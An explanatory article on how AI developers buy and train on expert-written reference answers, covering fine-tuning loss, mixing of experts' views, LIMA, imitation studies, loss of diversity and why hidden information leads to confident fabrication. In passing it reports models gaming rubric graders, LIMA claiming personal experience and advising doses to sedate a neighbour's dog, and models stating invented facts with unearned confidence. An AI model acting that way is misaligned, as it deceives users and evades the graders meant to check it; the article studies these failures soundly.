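# Expert-written reference answers as training targets, and what happens when the experts are wrong or disagree

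## What are expert-written reference answers, and how does a model learn from them?

A reference answer, or reference, is a reply to a prompt that an expert has written or approved and that an AI developer treats as correct or ideal. People in the industry also call it a gold answer. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, buy references in bulk from doctors, lawyers, programmers and people in many other professions. A developer can train a model to reproduce the expert's words, or let the model write its own answer and grade it against the expert's.

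In an invented but typical example, the prompt is "I take warfarin. Can I use ibuprofen for my back pain?" (Warfarin slows blood clotting.) A physician writes this reference answer: "Avoid ibuprofen unless the clinic that manages your warfarin agrees to it. Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining and interferes with clotting in its own way, so taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually safer, but tell the clinic if you need it for more than a few days, because it can strengthen warfarin's effect."

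Much of that answer reflects the physician's own choices. Another equally competent physician might have asked about age and kidney disease first, or said no in six words. Training on the answer teaches the model its medical content, tone, length and omissions together, and nothing in the text indicates which of these matter.

### How experts produce references

A contractor usually starts by writing a request that someone in the profession might plausibly make. They then write the ideal response and break it down into a rubric, a list of criteria for grading other answers. For the warfarin question, the criteria might be that an answer advises against ibuprofen, names bleeding as the reason, offers an alternative and sends the patient to the clinic. Other contractors then review the request, response and rubric. On some projects, one person writes the rubric first and another writes the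 ideal answer from it. Some developers also want experts to write out their reasoning step by step. Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* briefly describes the work as creating research questions, answers and evaluation materials to train language models.

Developers often want prompts that their current model gets wrong, since it would learn little from those it already handles. This makes writing prompts harder every year. The Information reported on an expert who could find three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model got wrong, but only one or two a week for its successor, GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025.

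AI developers usually get expert-written answers through a data company. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as firms that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some of them at hundreds of dollars an hour. Scale claims to have more than 700,000 degree holders, and Surge advertises Supreme Court litigators. Reporters have found out the most about Mercor. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in January 2026, Mercor was valued at $10 billion, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, and had OpenAI and Anthropic among its clients. By August 2026, it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

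That comes to about $133 per person per day, or two to three hours of work at the $50 to $60 an hour that Mercor offers generalists. So the typical contractor works part-time at a decent rate, and only a few earn the very high fees. A dermatologist can earn up to $250 an hour and a poet up to $150, according to the Journal, while a video editor started at no more than $45. The headline figure in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) is the top of the range.

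Besides writing ideal answers, many of these people judge text that a model wrote. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes this as editorial work, which is why reporters are good recruits for it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that an internal document reviewed by the news site 404 Media indicates that some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. It also reports that one worker told 404 Media that people lose their places "all the time" for letting a chatbot do the work.

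None of these figures measures the quality of a single answer. Pay and credentials are the closest public proxy, because strict non-disclosure agreements cover the work and developers seldom release the references they buy. Outsiders therefore learn about good and bad references mostly from data sets that researchers built or that someone published, and only partly from the commercial product.

### InstructGPT and what came after

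Training machines to copy people is older than chatbots. Paul Christiano pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy human labelers, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers, though few researchers describe their work as imitation. Christiano also co-wrote the paper that turned the idea into the standard method for training chatbots.

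*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. InstructGPT began as GPT-3, a base model, which means it had learned only to predict text. Such a model may follow a question with another question, because many web pages do. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, to write demonstrations, which were the answers they would want to see, for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also had to write the earliest prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the base GPT-3.

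OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to reproduce the demonstrations. It then had the contractors rank several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, it had the first model answer another 31,000 prompts without human answers, and adjusted it towards the outputs that the reward model scored highly.

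Contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, the rate of hallucination (unsupported statements presented as fact) fell from 41% to 21%. These gains come from the whole training process, not the demonstrations alone. To test the demonstrations directly, the paper compares the other models, including plain GPT-3, with a full-sized GPT-3 trained only on demonstrations, using the same customers' prompts. InstructGPT won about 73% of its comparisons with that model, against 85% with plain GPT-3, which suggests that the demonstrations closed part of the gap and the later steps closed the rest. Two GPT-3 models trained on large public collections of language tasks did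 slightly worse than the one trained on demonstrations, though those collections differ from the demonstrations in both prompts and answers.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had absorbed the standards of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than "human values" in any broader sense. In 2022, most of the work did not require specialists. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, and about another tenth asked for brainstorming. As chatbots improved and people asked them harder questions, the contractors had to know more. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, gives the example of medical advice, which takes medical training to judge. Scale AI supplied much of the early rating work, and Surge AI grew quietly alongside it.

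Since then, developers have kept the demonstrations and added to them. The largest addition is rubrics, which let a program score answers that have no single correct form. Advisor Perspectives reports that developers use rubrics to train models as well as to evaluate them.

### What training does with the answer

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to give the references higher probability. A reference used this way is called a target, and the model is trained to reproduce it word by word.

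The model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Training on the warfarin answer starts by feeding in the prompt and reading off the probability that the model gives to the physician's first token. The loss for that token, the number that training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Then comes the second token, and here the model receives the physician's actual first token as context, whatever it would have written itself. The procedure goes on in this way to the end of the answer. For a reference with tokens y₁ to y_T and a prompt x, the total is

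loss = −ln q(y₁ | x) − ln q(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − ln q(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁),

where q stands for the model's probabilities. An optimiser works out how each parameter affects this sum and moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it. The developer repeats this over thousands of references.

Suppose the physician had written only "Avoid ibuprofen." and that this makes three tokens. The probabilities here are made up, but the arithmetic is what a real training run performs:

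| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| ibuprofen | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Whole answer | 0.09 | 2.41 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The probability of the whole answer is the product of the three token probabilities, and its loss is the sum of the three token losses, because logarithms turn products into sums. The model would write exactly this answer 9% of the time before training and 48% of the time afterwards.

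Training pushes hardest on the tokens in the expert's answer that the model gave the lowest probability. The upward push on a reference token's raw score, before it is converted into a probability, equals one minus the probability the token already has. "Avoid" has a probability of 0.2, so it gets a push of 0.8, while the full stop has a probability of 0.9 and gets a push of 0.1.

If the physician mistakenly writes "Take ibuprofen," the computation is the same. Suppose the model, having been trained on a good deal of medical text, gives "Take" a probability of only 0.05. The loss on that token is then 3.00, and the token receives a push of 0.95, which is stronger than the push that the correct "Avoid" received. The loss falls when the model matches what experts write, and no part of the computation checks whether the answer is true, so any accuracy the model gains from references comes from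 the experts' accuracy.

### Many experts, one model

A developer buys references from thousands of people, and they do not all write the same thing. We can still work out exactly what the model should output to minimize its loss.

Take a prompt x and let y be a complete answer. Suppose that a share w_i of the references comes from expert i, that the shares add up to 1, and that expert i writes y with probability p_i(y|x). A reference picked at random is then y with probability

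m(y|x) = Σ_i w_i p_i(y|x).

The average loss of a model that gives y the probability q(y|x) is

L(q) = −Σ_y m(y|x) ln q(y|x).

The experts enter this formula only through their mixture m. To find the best q, compare its loss with the loss of a model that outputs m itself:

L(q) − L(m) = −Σ_y m(y|x) ln [ q(y|x) / m(y|x) ].

For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, and the two are equal only at t = 1. Putting q/m in place of t shows that the right-hand side is at least Σ_y m(y|x) − Σ_y q(y|x), taken over the answers that experts do write. The first sum is 1 and the second cannot exceed 1, so the difference is never negative, and it reaches zero only when q equals m everywhere. The loss is lowest when

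q(y|x) = Σ_i w_i p_i(y|x).

Suppose two physicians write the reference answers on taking warfarin with ibuprofen. Dr A writes 60% of them and always advises against the combination. Dr B writes the other 40%; half the time she advises against it, and half the time she allows a short course alongside a drug that protects the stomach. Together, their references advise against the combination in 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of cases and allow it in 20%. A model that reproduces this split has an average loss of 0.50 (counting only the choice between the two pieces of advice), while one that advises against the combination 95% of the time has a loss of 0.64. If Dr A is right, the second model gives patients better advice, but training still penalizes it more than the first.

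Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, state the result for k experts who contribute equally, so every w_i is 1/k. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) lets the weights depend on the prompt, which fits practice better because cardiologists write most of the answers about hearts and tax lawyers write most of those about trusts. Each expert's weight is their share of the reference answers for that kind of prompt. Unless the developer deliberately adjusts the weights for competence, a fast writer with a weak grasp of the subject can outweigh a slow one who knows it well.

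Each answer the model gives tends to follow one physician rather than blend their views. The model writes one token at a time, and each token changes which physician it is likely to imitate in the rest of the answer. If Dr B tends to open with "It depends" and Dr A never does, an answer that begins with those words will continue as Dr B would. Asked the same question a hundred times, the model will advise against the combination roughly eighty times and in favour of it twenty times, each time as confidently as the physician it is imitating.

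The derivation is exact, but Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and a learner that can choose any function. A real model sees a limited number of references, often only one per prompt, and could reach a lower training loss by memorising them and giving each a probability of 1. The mixture arises because the model treats similar prompts alike and the prompt doesn't show which expert will answer. Fine-tuning also starts from a base model with its own tendencies and stops long before it has overwritten them all. The mixture is therefore best read as what the model moves towards as it trains on the references, and how far it moves depends on the amount of training.

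### Copying an answer and grading against it

The physician's text, unchanged, can also serve as a yardstick, which is a reference that a grader uses to score the model's own answers and that the model never has to copy. The grader may be a program that looks for a matching number, or another language model that reads both texts and decides whether they agree. A sensible grader using the warfarin reference would give full marks to the answer "No, the bleeding risk is too high; try paracetamol and let your clinic know." The same answer would be a very poor match if the reference were a target, because the two texts share hardly any words.

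Reference answers can be used to grade a model in tests or in training, and an error has different consequences in each. In a test, a wrong reference gives the model a wrong score, but the model doesn't learn from it. This also applies to DistressBench, a test that Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, built from 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, although it uses rubrics by licensed clinicians instead of full reference answers. In training, grading against a wrong reference steers the model towards answers that agree with the mistake, though in its own words. A finding that many "gold" answers in a well-known test are wrong is therefore evidence about scores. It gives reason to suspect that training targets made in a similar way contain similar errors, but it isn't evidence of what a model learns from them.

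Training with a yardstick usually means reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader gives each one a number, called the reward, and the optimiser makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the rest less likely. It thus maximises Σ_y q(y|x) r(x,y), the average reward r over the model's own answers. This has a quite different optimum from the fine-tuning loss. If the grader gives 1 to advice against ibuprofen and 0 to advice in favour, RL left to run pushes the share of answers advising against it towards 100%, rather than matching Dr A and Dr B's split of 80 to 20. RL can therefore favour true answers, provided the grader can recognise them. If the grader is fallible, the model also learns to exploit the grader's weaknesses, and Scale Labs warns of rubric-trained models whose scores keep rising while the real quality of their answers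 falls. RL also can't reinforce good answers until the model at least occasionally writes one unaided, which is one reason developers tend to begin with demonstrations.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or a grader has judged to be better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. It needs neither a perfect answer nor a numerical score. In 2022, OpenAI used the contractors' comparisons to train a reward model, then ran reinforcement learning against that model. Later methods train the language model on the pairs directly. The physician's answer can serve as the better one in a pair, with the model's own draft as the worse. A mediocre reference is still useful if it is better than the draft, but if somebody ranks a flawed reference above a sound draft, the model learns to move away from the sound draft. Because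 only the gap between the two probabilities counts, the probability of the better answer can even fall during training, as long as that of the worse one falls faster.

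## What does a model copy from expert answers: knowledge, skill or style?

A physician's answer about warfarin contains a fact (ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding), a skill (weighing one painkiller against another for a particular patient) and a style (three calm sentences that end by pointing to the clinic). Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on all three in the same way, but the model doesn't need them equally. A base model's training data includes a great deal of medical text, which probably repeats the advice about ibuprofen many times, but the model doesn't consistently respond to patients' questions by answering them. The reference answers may therefore teach it little medicine and mostly change its style.

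The damage a bad reference answer can do depends partly on how much the model copies besides style. If it copied only style, a physician's mistake about a dose would do little harm, but her habit of sounding certain could do a lot.

### A thousand examples

The best-known form of this claim is the superficial alignment hypothesis, from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, and that fine-tuning then teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a small number of good examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

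"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. These included 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. Crowd workers then compared the new model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, and in 65% of comparisons with an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

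When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller LLaMA model on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's helpfulness scores for its outputs stayed flat. Filtering the answers for quality and style raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale. A few examples were also enough to bring out better conversation in LIMA, which had trained on none. After it trained on 30 conversations, the share of its chat replies rated excellent rose from 45% to 76%. LIMA's answers also improved while it was getting worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it had not seen, so a low loss on unseen references doesn't guarantee good answers.

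LIMA's results are good evidence that a capable base model needs little data to start behaving like an assistant. They are weaker evidence about knowledge, because the raters chose the answer they preferred and nobody checked the facts systematically. In one published transcript, LIMA wrote a fluent story about Apollo 11 in which Buzz Aldrin stepped onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong.

### Manner without ability

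Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed how much such raters can miss in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, most of which users had posted online. The targets came from a stronger model rather than human experts, but the training method was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

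Tests with checkable answers gave a different picture. Training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations brought no improvement over the base model on any test of knowledge, coding or problem solving that the researchers tried. One of these was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
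|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The imitators copied its style much more successfully. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81% of the time. When the researchers ran ChatGPT a second time, it used a list again 83% of the time. Asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, an imitator wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was wrong throughout.

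The table probably exaggerates how much knowledge the models lost and gained. The test accepts only an exact match with a short answer, so a model trained to chat can fail even when its reply contains the right answer. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the falling scores to the mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. Likewise, some of the gain from the short factual questions may come from learning to answer in a few words. Still, the imitators improved only on the kind of task that their references contained, and raters without specialist knowledge couldn't see the difference.

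### Testing the claim since then

Scores on objective tests can keep rising long after helpfulness ratings have levelled off. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples and tested them on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Performance followed a power law, with each doubling of the examples bringing roughly the same proportional gain. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". The flat curve in *LIMA* came from a chatbot's ratings of helpfulness, whereas these tests had right answers, so the difference is what we would expect if a model learns style quickly and skill slowly.

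Part of the quarrel was over words, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity that researchers can estimate. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help:

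C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

The program P may contain training examples, changes to the parameters or a prompt, all of which count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on its length. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough to get strong results from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which supports Zhou and colleagues. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained usually took a program of megabytes or gigabytes. Further training cut the length needed for the same performance by several orders of magnitude. On this account, pretraining supplies the ability, and later training makes it much easier to reach.

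A short program can still change a model's behavior a lot. Plain English takes about six bytes a word, so 151 kilobytes can hold about 25,000 words of instructions. Even if adaptation is superficial in this sense, it can carry a dangerous mistake, such as "Recommend ibuprofen with warfarin", which takes only 33 bytes.

Facts seem to be the hardest thing to add. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained five LLaMA models on short questions about places, then tested them on similar questions without any source to consult. Accuracy peaked after only 240 examples and was up to 14% lower with 1,920. Training on references whose facts were unfamiliar to the base model gave especially poor results (see the next section). The researchers then restored the original values of the parameters that fine-tuning had changed most. They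 could undo up to 90% of the changes without harming accuracy, and in some cases accuracy rose by more than 10%. Most of the changes therefore did not improve the model's factual recall. Other work compares the probabilities of individual tokens before and after fine-tuning, and *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises it as showing that the changes fall mainly on tokens that carry style.

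Models also fail to learn some reference answers. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models until the loss stopped falling, then tested them on the same examples. To score free-form answers consistently, they turned each example into a multiple-choice question with the reference as the right option among plausible wrong ones. An example counted as unlearned if the model chose correctly in fewer than 20% of its attempts, meaning none out of five. Across ten data sets, models failed to learn 15.3% of the examples on average.

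Xue and colleagues traced these failures to five causes:

- The base model lacked background that the reference took for granted.
- The base model already held a contrary belief with high confidence.
- Two references contradicted each other.
- Later training overwrote what the model had learned from earlier examples.
- The pattern was rare or complicated, and the model had too little training on it.

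The researchers tested each suspected cause by trying a fix for it. To supply missing background knowledge, they collected about 20 documents on each unfamiliar topic, trained the model to predict that text mixed with ordinary text, and then repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests rose by 9 to 14 points, while fine-tuning for longer on the references helped very little. The fixes for the other causes added one to three points each. A developer whose model lacks knowledge of a new drug should therefore expect a larger gain from training it on articles about the drug than from buying more reference answers that mention it.

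The 15.3% figure is rough. With four options, a model that guesses at random has about a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts, and the test would then count the example as learned. Picking the right option is also easier than writing it. The true share of references that a model can't reproduce in its own answers may be considerably higher.

### What scientists admit about their own papers

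If fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a base model nearly has, the choice of reference answers determines which ones. A 2026 experiment tested this with scientists' statements about the weaknesses of their own work.

Zhao, Cao and Ling (2026), in *Where Research Ideation Begins*, wanted a model that could read a paper and name shortcomings for other researchers to work on. The authors of a paper seem to be the natural teachers, since they know it best and usually list its limitations themselves. But they also choose what to admit. Zhao and colleagues therefore made another set of references from what happened after publication. A language model read the opening parts of later papers that cited the original, and picked out any shortcoming of the original that a later paper gave as a reason for its own work. An automatic check then kept a shortcoming only if it met four conditions:

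- The later paper attributed it to the original, or to a named family of methods that included it.
- It was consistent with what the original paper said.
- It named something specific, such as a component or an assumption.
- The later paper's main contribution tried to fix it.

Two annotators examined 400 of the accepted cases and found that 87% met every condition.

The researchers then trained four copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. All four used the same 1,240 papers, the same training procedure and the same number of references (2,795), of similar length (roughly 19 tokens). Only the source of the references differed. One copy learned from the authors' own statements, one from peer reviewers' comments, one from flaws that researchers had planted in papers, and one from shortcomings that later papers had pursued. Each copy then read unseen papers from 2024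 and 2025 and named three limitations of each paper.

A grader from a different model family compared these answers with the shortcomings that later papers addressed. Suppose a later paper tried to fix a method whose computation grows with the square of the text's length, making it unusable for long documents. An answer that says the model needs a lot of computation scores 0.2. One that says its attention module (the part that relates words to each other) handles long texts poorly scores 0.6, and one that identifies the exact problem scores 1. Each answer can match only one shortcoming, and the total is divided by the number of shortcomings recorded for that paper. For example, three answers scoring 1, 0.6 and 0.2 against four recorded shortcomings give 1.8 / 4 = 0.45. The average over all papers is the graded recall. A stricter version counts only exact matches.

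| References used in training | Graded recall | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B as released) | 0.204 | 0.079 |
| Authors' own statements | 0.193 | 0.072 |
| Peer reviewers' comments | 0.219 | 0.081 |
| Planted flaws | 0.236 | 0.087 |
| Shortcomings pursued by later papers | 0.353 | 0.172 |

Learning from the authors left the model no better at this task, and possibly slightly worse. It did learn to write what authors write about their limitations, scoring 0.47 when the researchers compared its answers on unseen papers with the authors' own. But those limitations have little in common with what other people later try to fix. Authors may not notice the deeper flaw, or they may prefer to mention something harmless, such as having tested only on English. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces whatever the experts habitually write, so it reproduces their omissions as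 well.

The number of references seems to have mattered much less than their source. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on shortcomings pursued by later work from 4,304 papers, more than three times as many, and it scored 0.352. They also found signs that the models already had some of the relevant judgment. When a model had to pick the shortcoming that later work pursued from a list of eight, accuracy rose from 15% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 37% for the largest, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Larger models were no better at naming such shortcomings without a list to choose from, but training on suitable references improved the eight-billion-parameter model's answers.

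The comparison somewhat favours the winner, because the same procedure produced its training references and the test. Later work is also an imperfect standard, since researchers may leave a serious flaw alone for lack of money or time. Zhao and colleagues call pursuit a proxy for whether a limitation can be acted on, not a measure of its scientific value. Human judgments offer some independent support. Three annotators with experience in the field judged that 71% of the limitations from the model trained on the larger set were both true of the paper and specific enough to act on, against 58% for an untrained Qwen3 model four times its size. The trained model did slightly worse on truth alone, at 87% against 92%, but vague limitations are easier to get right.

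### How references fix a style

The writers in that experiment shared a habit in what they said, though no one had told them to. Developers often create shared habits of style on purpose by giving every contractor the same writing guide. Zhou and colleagues also sought a consistent style for *LIMA*. They kept only Stack Exchange answers between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long and discarded those written in the first person. In the answers they wrote themselves, they aimed for one tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. Their early experiments suggested that this consistency improved the model.

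The length and format of the reference answers affect what the model learns. Every reference ends with a special token that marks the end of the answer, and the model learns how likely that token is at each point. If no reference ends before 1,200 characters, a question that needs only a six-word reply will tend to get several paragraphs. If most references open with an acknowledgement and continue with a list, most of the model's answers will too, even where a list makes no sense.

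With only one reference answer per prompt, the training data omits alternatives, such as another physician's six-word reply. The model can still learn some variety from how different physicians answer similar questions, but a strict writing guide removes that variety too.

Expressed confidence is the most troublesome part of a style to copy. A physician writes "Avoid ibuprofen" without hedging because she knows the answer. The model learns the firm wording, but the text doesn't show why she was sure, so the model may use the same wording when it is guessing. In Gudibande and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's answers to be authoritative in tone, and 98% after training on ChatGPT's answers. Models trained on the same conversations answered only 10% to 15% of the questions in the Natural Questions benchmark correctly. When nearly every answer sounds authoritative,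 readers can't use tone to tell which ones are correct.

LIMA also copied the way experts claim experience. When a user wanted something to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, the model replied that it had used an antihistamine to quiet dogs before, then discussed doses.

If experts hedge where they are unsure, a model trained on their answers would learn to hedge too, which is an improvement. But it would learn to hedge on the questions that experts are unsure about, which aren't necessarily the ones the model is unsure about.

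### Measuring the loss of variety

A simple measure of diversity is the chance that two answers, picked at random, are of different kinds. If a share s_k of the answers is of kind k, then

D = 1 − Σ_k s_k².

D is 0 when all the answers are alike. In the earlier example, 80% of the physicians' references advised against combining the drugs and 20% allowed it, so D = 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. The same formula works for style. Gudibande and colleagues' base model gave answers in an authoritative tone 57% of the time, so D = 0.49. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised that share to 98%, which lowered D to 0.04. This drop is in the range of tone across many prompts, not the range of answers to one prompt.

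Supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduce diversity in different ways. Because supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards the experts' own mixture, its answers can stay as varied as the references. Preference training favours whatever raters like better, even when they like it only slightly better. In its usual form, the developer rewards preferred answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If q₀ is the starting model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best result is

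q(y|x) ∝ q₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β ).

Suppose a model gives short and long answers equally often, and raters prefer the long one 60% of the time. The standard way of turning preferences into rewards gives the long answer a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, a common setting, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by e^4.05, or about 58. The model then writes long answers 98% of the time, and D falls from 0.50 to 0.03, even though raters prefer the short answer 40% of the time.

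To compare answers in open-ended writing, researchers usually convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculate how similar the lists are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that chatbots repeat themselves and one another. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers used either a river or weaving. When they asked one model the same open-ended question repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical, in about four cases out of five. The models had all gone through several kinds of training, so the result doesn't show which kind caused the repetition.

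*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) tracked the diversity of creative writing from one family of models, Tülu 3, through its stages of training. On a similar measure of diversity, the model scored about 21% after supervised fine-tuning and about 11% after preference training, which was less than a quarter of the base model's diversity. Supervised fine-tuning removed roughly half of the original diversity, and preference training removed roughly half of what remained. Some of the loss from supervised fine-tuning is welcome, because a base model's outputs vary partly by going off topic.

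### Learning from a single author

Training on a single writer's work can improve a model's prose, even though that is about as narrow a set of references as a developer could choose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked people with graduate training in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of award-winning authors. They had chatbots do the same, and readers compared the passages without knowing which ones people had written.

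When the chatbots worked from instructions and samples in the prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human writers. The odds ratio for the AI's writing quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, expert readers favoured the AI, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. The researchers attribute much of the change to the loss of clichés and other mannerisms that readers associate with chatbots.

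Narrow references therefore don't have to produce dull writing. A house style that thousands of contractors can follow tends to lack what makes one author distinctive, and fine-tuning on a good author can replace it with a better style. The finding applies to short literary passages, which readers judge mostly on style, and it gives no reason to think that an author's books would make a model more accurate. Such a model also still writes in only one voice, so a publisher that wanted fifty voices would need fifty fine-tuned versions, or one model trained to switch between authors on request.

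For much professional work, customers want a uniform style. A nurse can find the dose faster if every discharge summary puts it in the same place, and a company may want all its customer-support replies in one voice and even reward that voice directly during training. Some habits of style also protect people. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models produced less toxic text as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they copied its caution as well as its lists. Uniformity does more harm when a prompt has many good answers, such as a request for a story or for treatment options. For such prompts, a developer can set one layout and still ask several experts to fill it in independently.

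## Why can a correct expert answer still teach a model to make things up?

A true answer can be bad training data if the expert had information the model lacks. The expert may have looked the fact up in records the model can't access, or may remember a fact the base model never learned. Either way, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model to confidently state something specific that it has no way to get right.

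### When only the expert can see the file

A customer asks a company, "When will my payment arrive?" An employee looks up the date in the customer's file and replies, "Your payment arrives on Friday." The reply is correct, so a reviewer approves it, and the developer uses it as a target along with thousands of similar replies. But the training prompt contains only the customer's question, not the file.

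The mixture result for many experts applies here with one change. Earlier, the model couldn't tell which expert would answer. Now it can't tell what is in the file. Let P(f|x) be the probability that the file contains f, given the question x, and let p(y|x,f) be the probability that an employee who has read f writes the answer y. The loss is lowest when

q(y|x) = Σ_f P(f|x) p(y|x,f).

Suppose payments are equally likely to arrive on any of the five weekdays, whatever the customer writes. The trained model then gives each day a probability of 0.2. It names one day as firmly as the employees did, and it is right one time in five. It would be right just as often if it always named Friday. If 40% of payments arrived on Friday and 15% on each of the other days, a model that named days in those proportions would be right 0.4² + 4 × 0.15² = 25% of the time.

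Buying more references doesn't help, because with five equally likely days, the average loss on the weekday can't fall below ln 5, or 1.61. The model doesn't learn to admit ignorance either, because no employee ever wrote "I can't see your payment date." Suppose a model used that sentence half the time and divided the other half equally among the five days. It would mislead fewer customers, but training would penalise it, because it would give the correct day a probability of only 0.1 and its loss would rise to 2.30.

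### How a guess becomes evidence

The invented date can also distort the rest of the conversation. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a game in which one box contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's games, but not told where the prize was, learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

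Now the model plays. It picks a box at random, and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, though the true chance is one half. In the records, the choice of box was good evidence of where the prize was, because the expert knew. The model's own choice is no evidence at all, but the model processes both in the same way. If θ is the location of the prize and a is the choice of box, then

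P(θ|a) ∝ P(θ) P(a|θ), while P(θ|do(a)) = P(θ).

The first formula is correct when the expert made the choice, and the second when the model did. Ortega and colleagues mark the model's choices with "do", the standard notation for an action imposed from outside. A model trained to predict the records uses the first formula for both kinds of choice.

The same thing can happen with the payment. Suppose every payment takes two days, so one that arrives on Friday left on Wednesday. The model guesses "Friday", and the customer asks whether the money has been sent. With "Friday" already in the conversation, the model will say, with a probability close to 1, that the money left on Wednesday, even though the correct probability of that is still 0.2 because "Friday" was a guess. The second invented detail looks to the customer like confirmation of the first.

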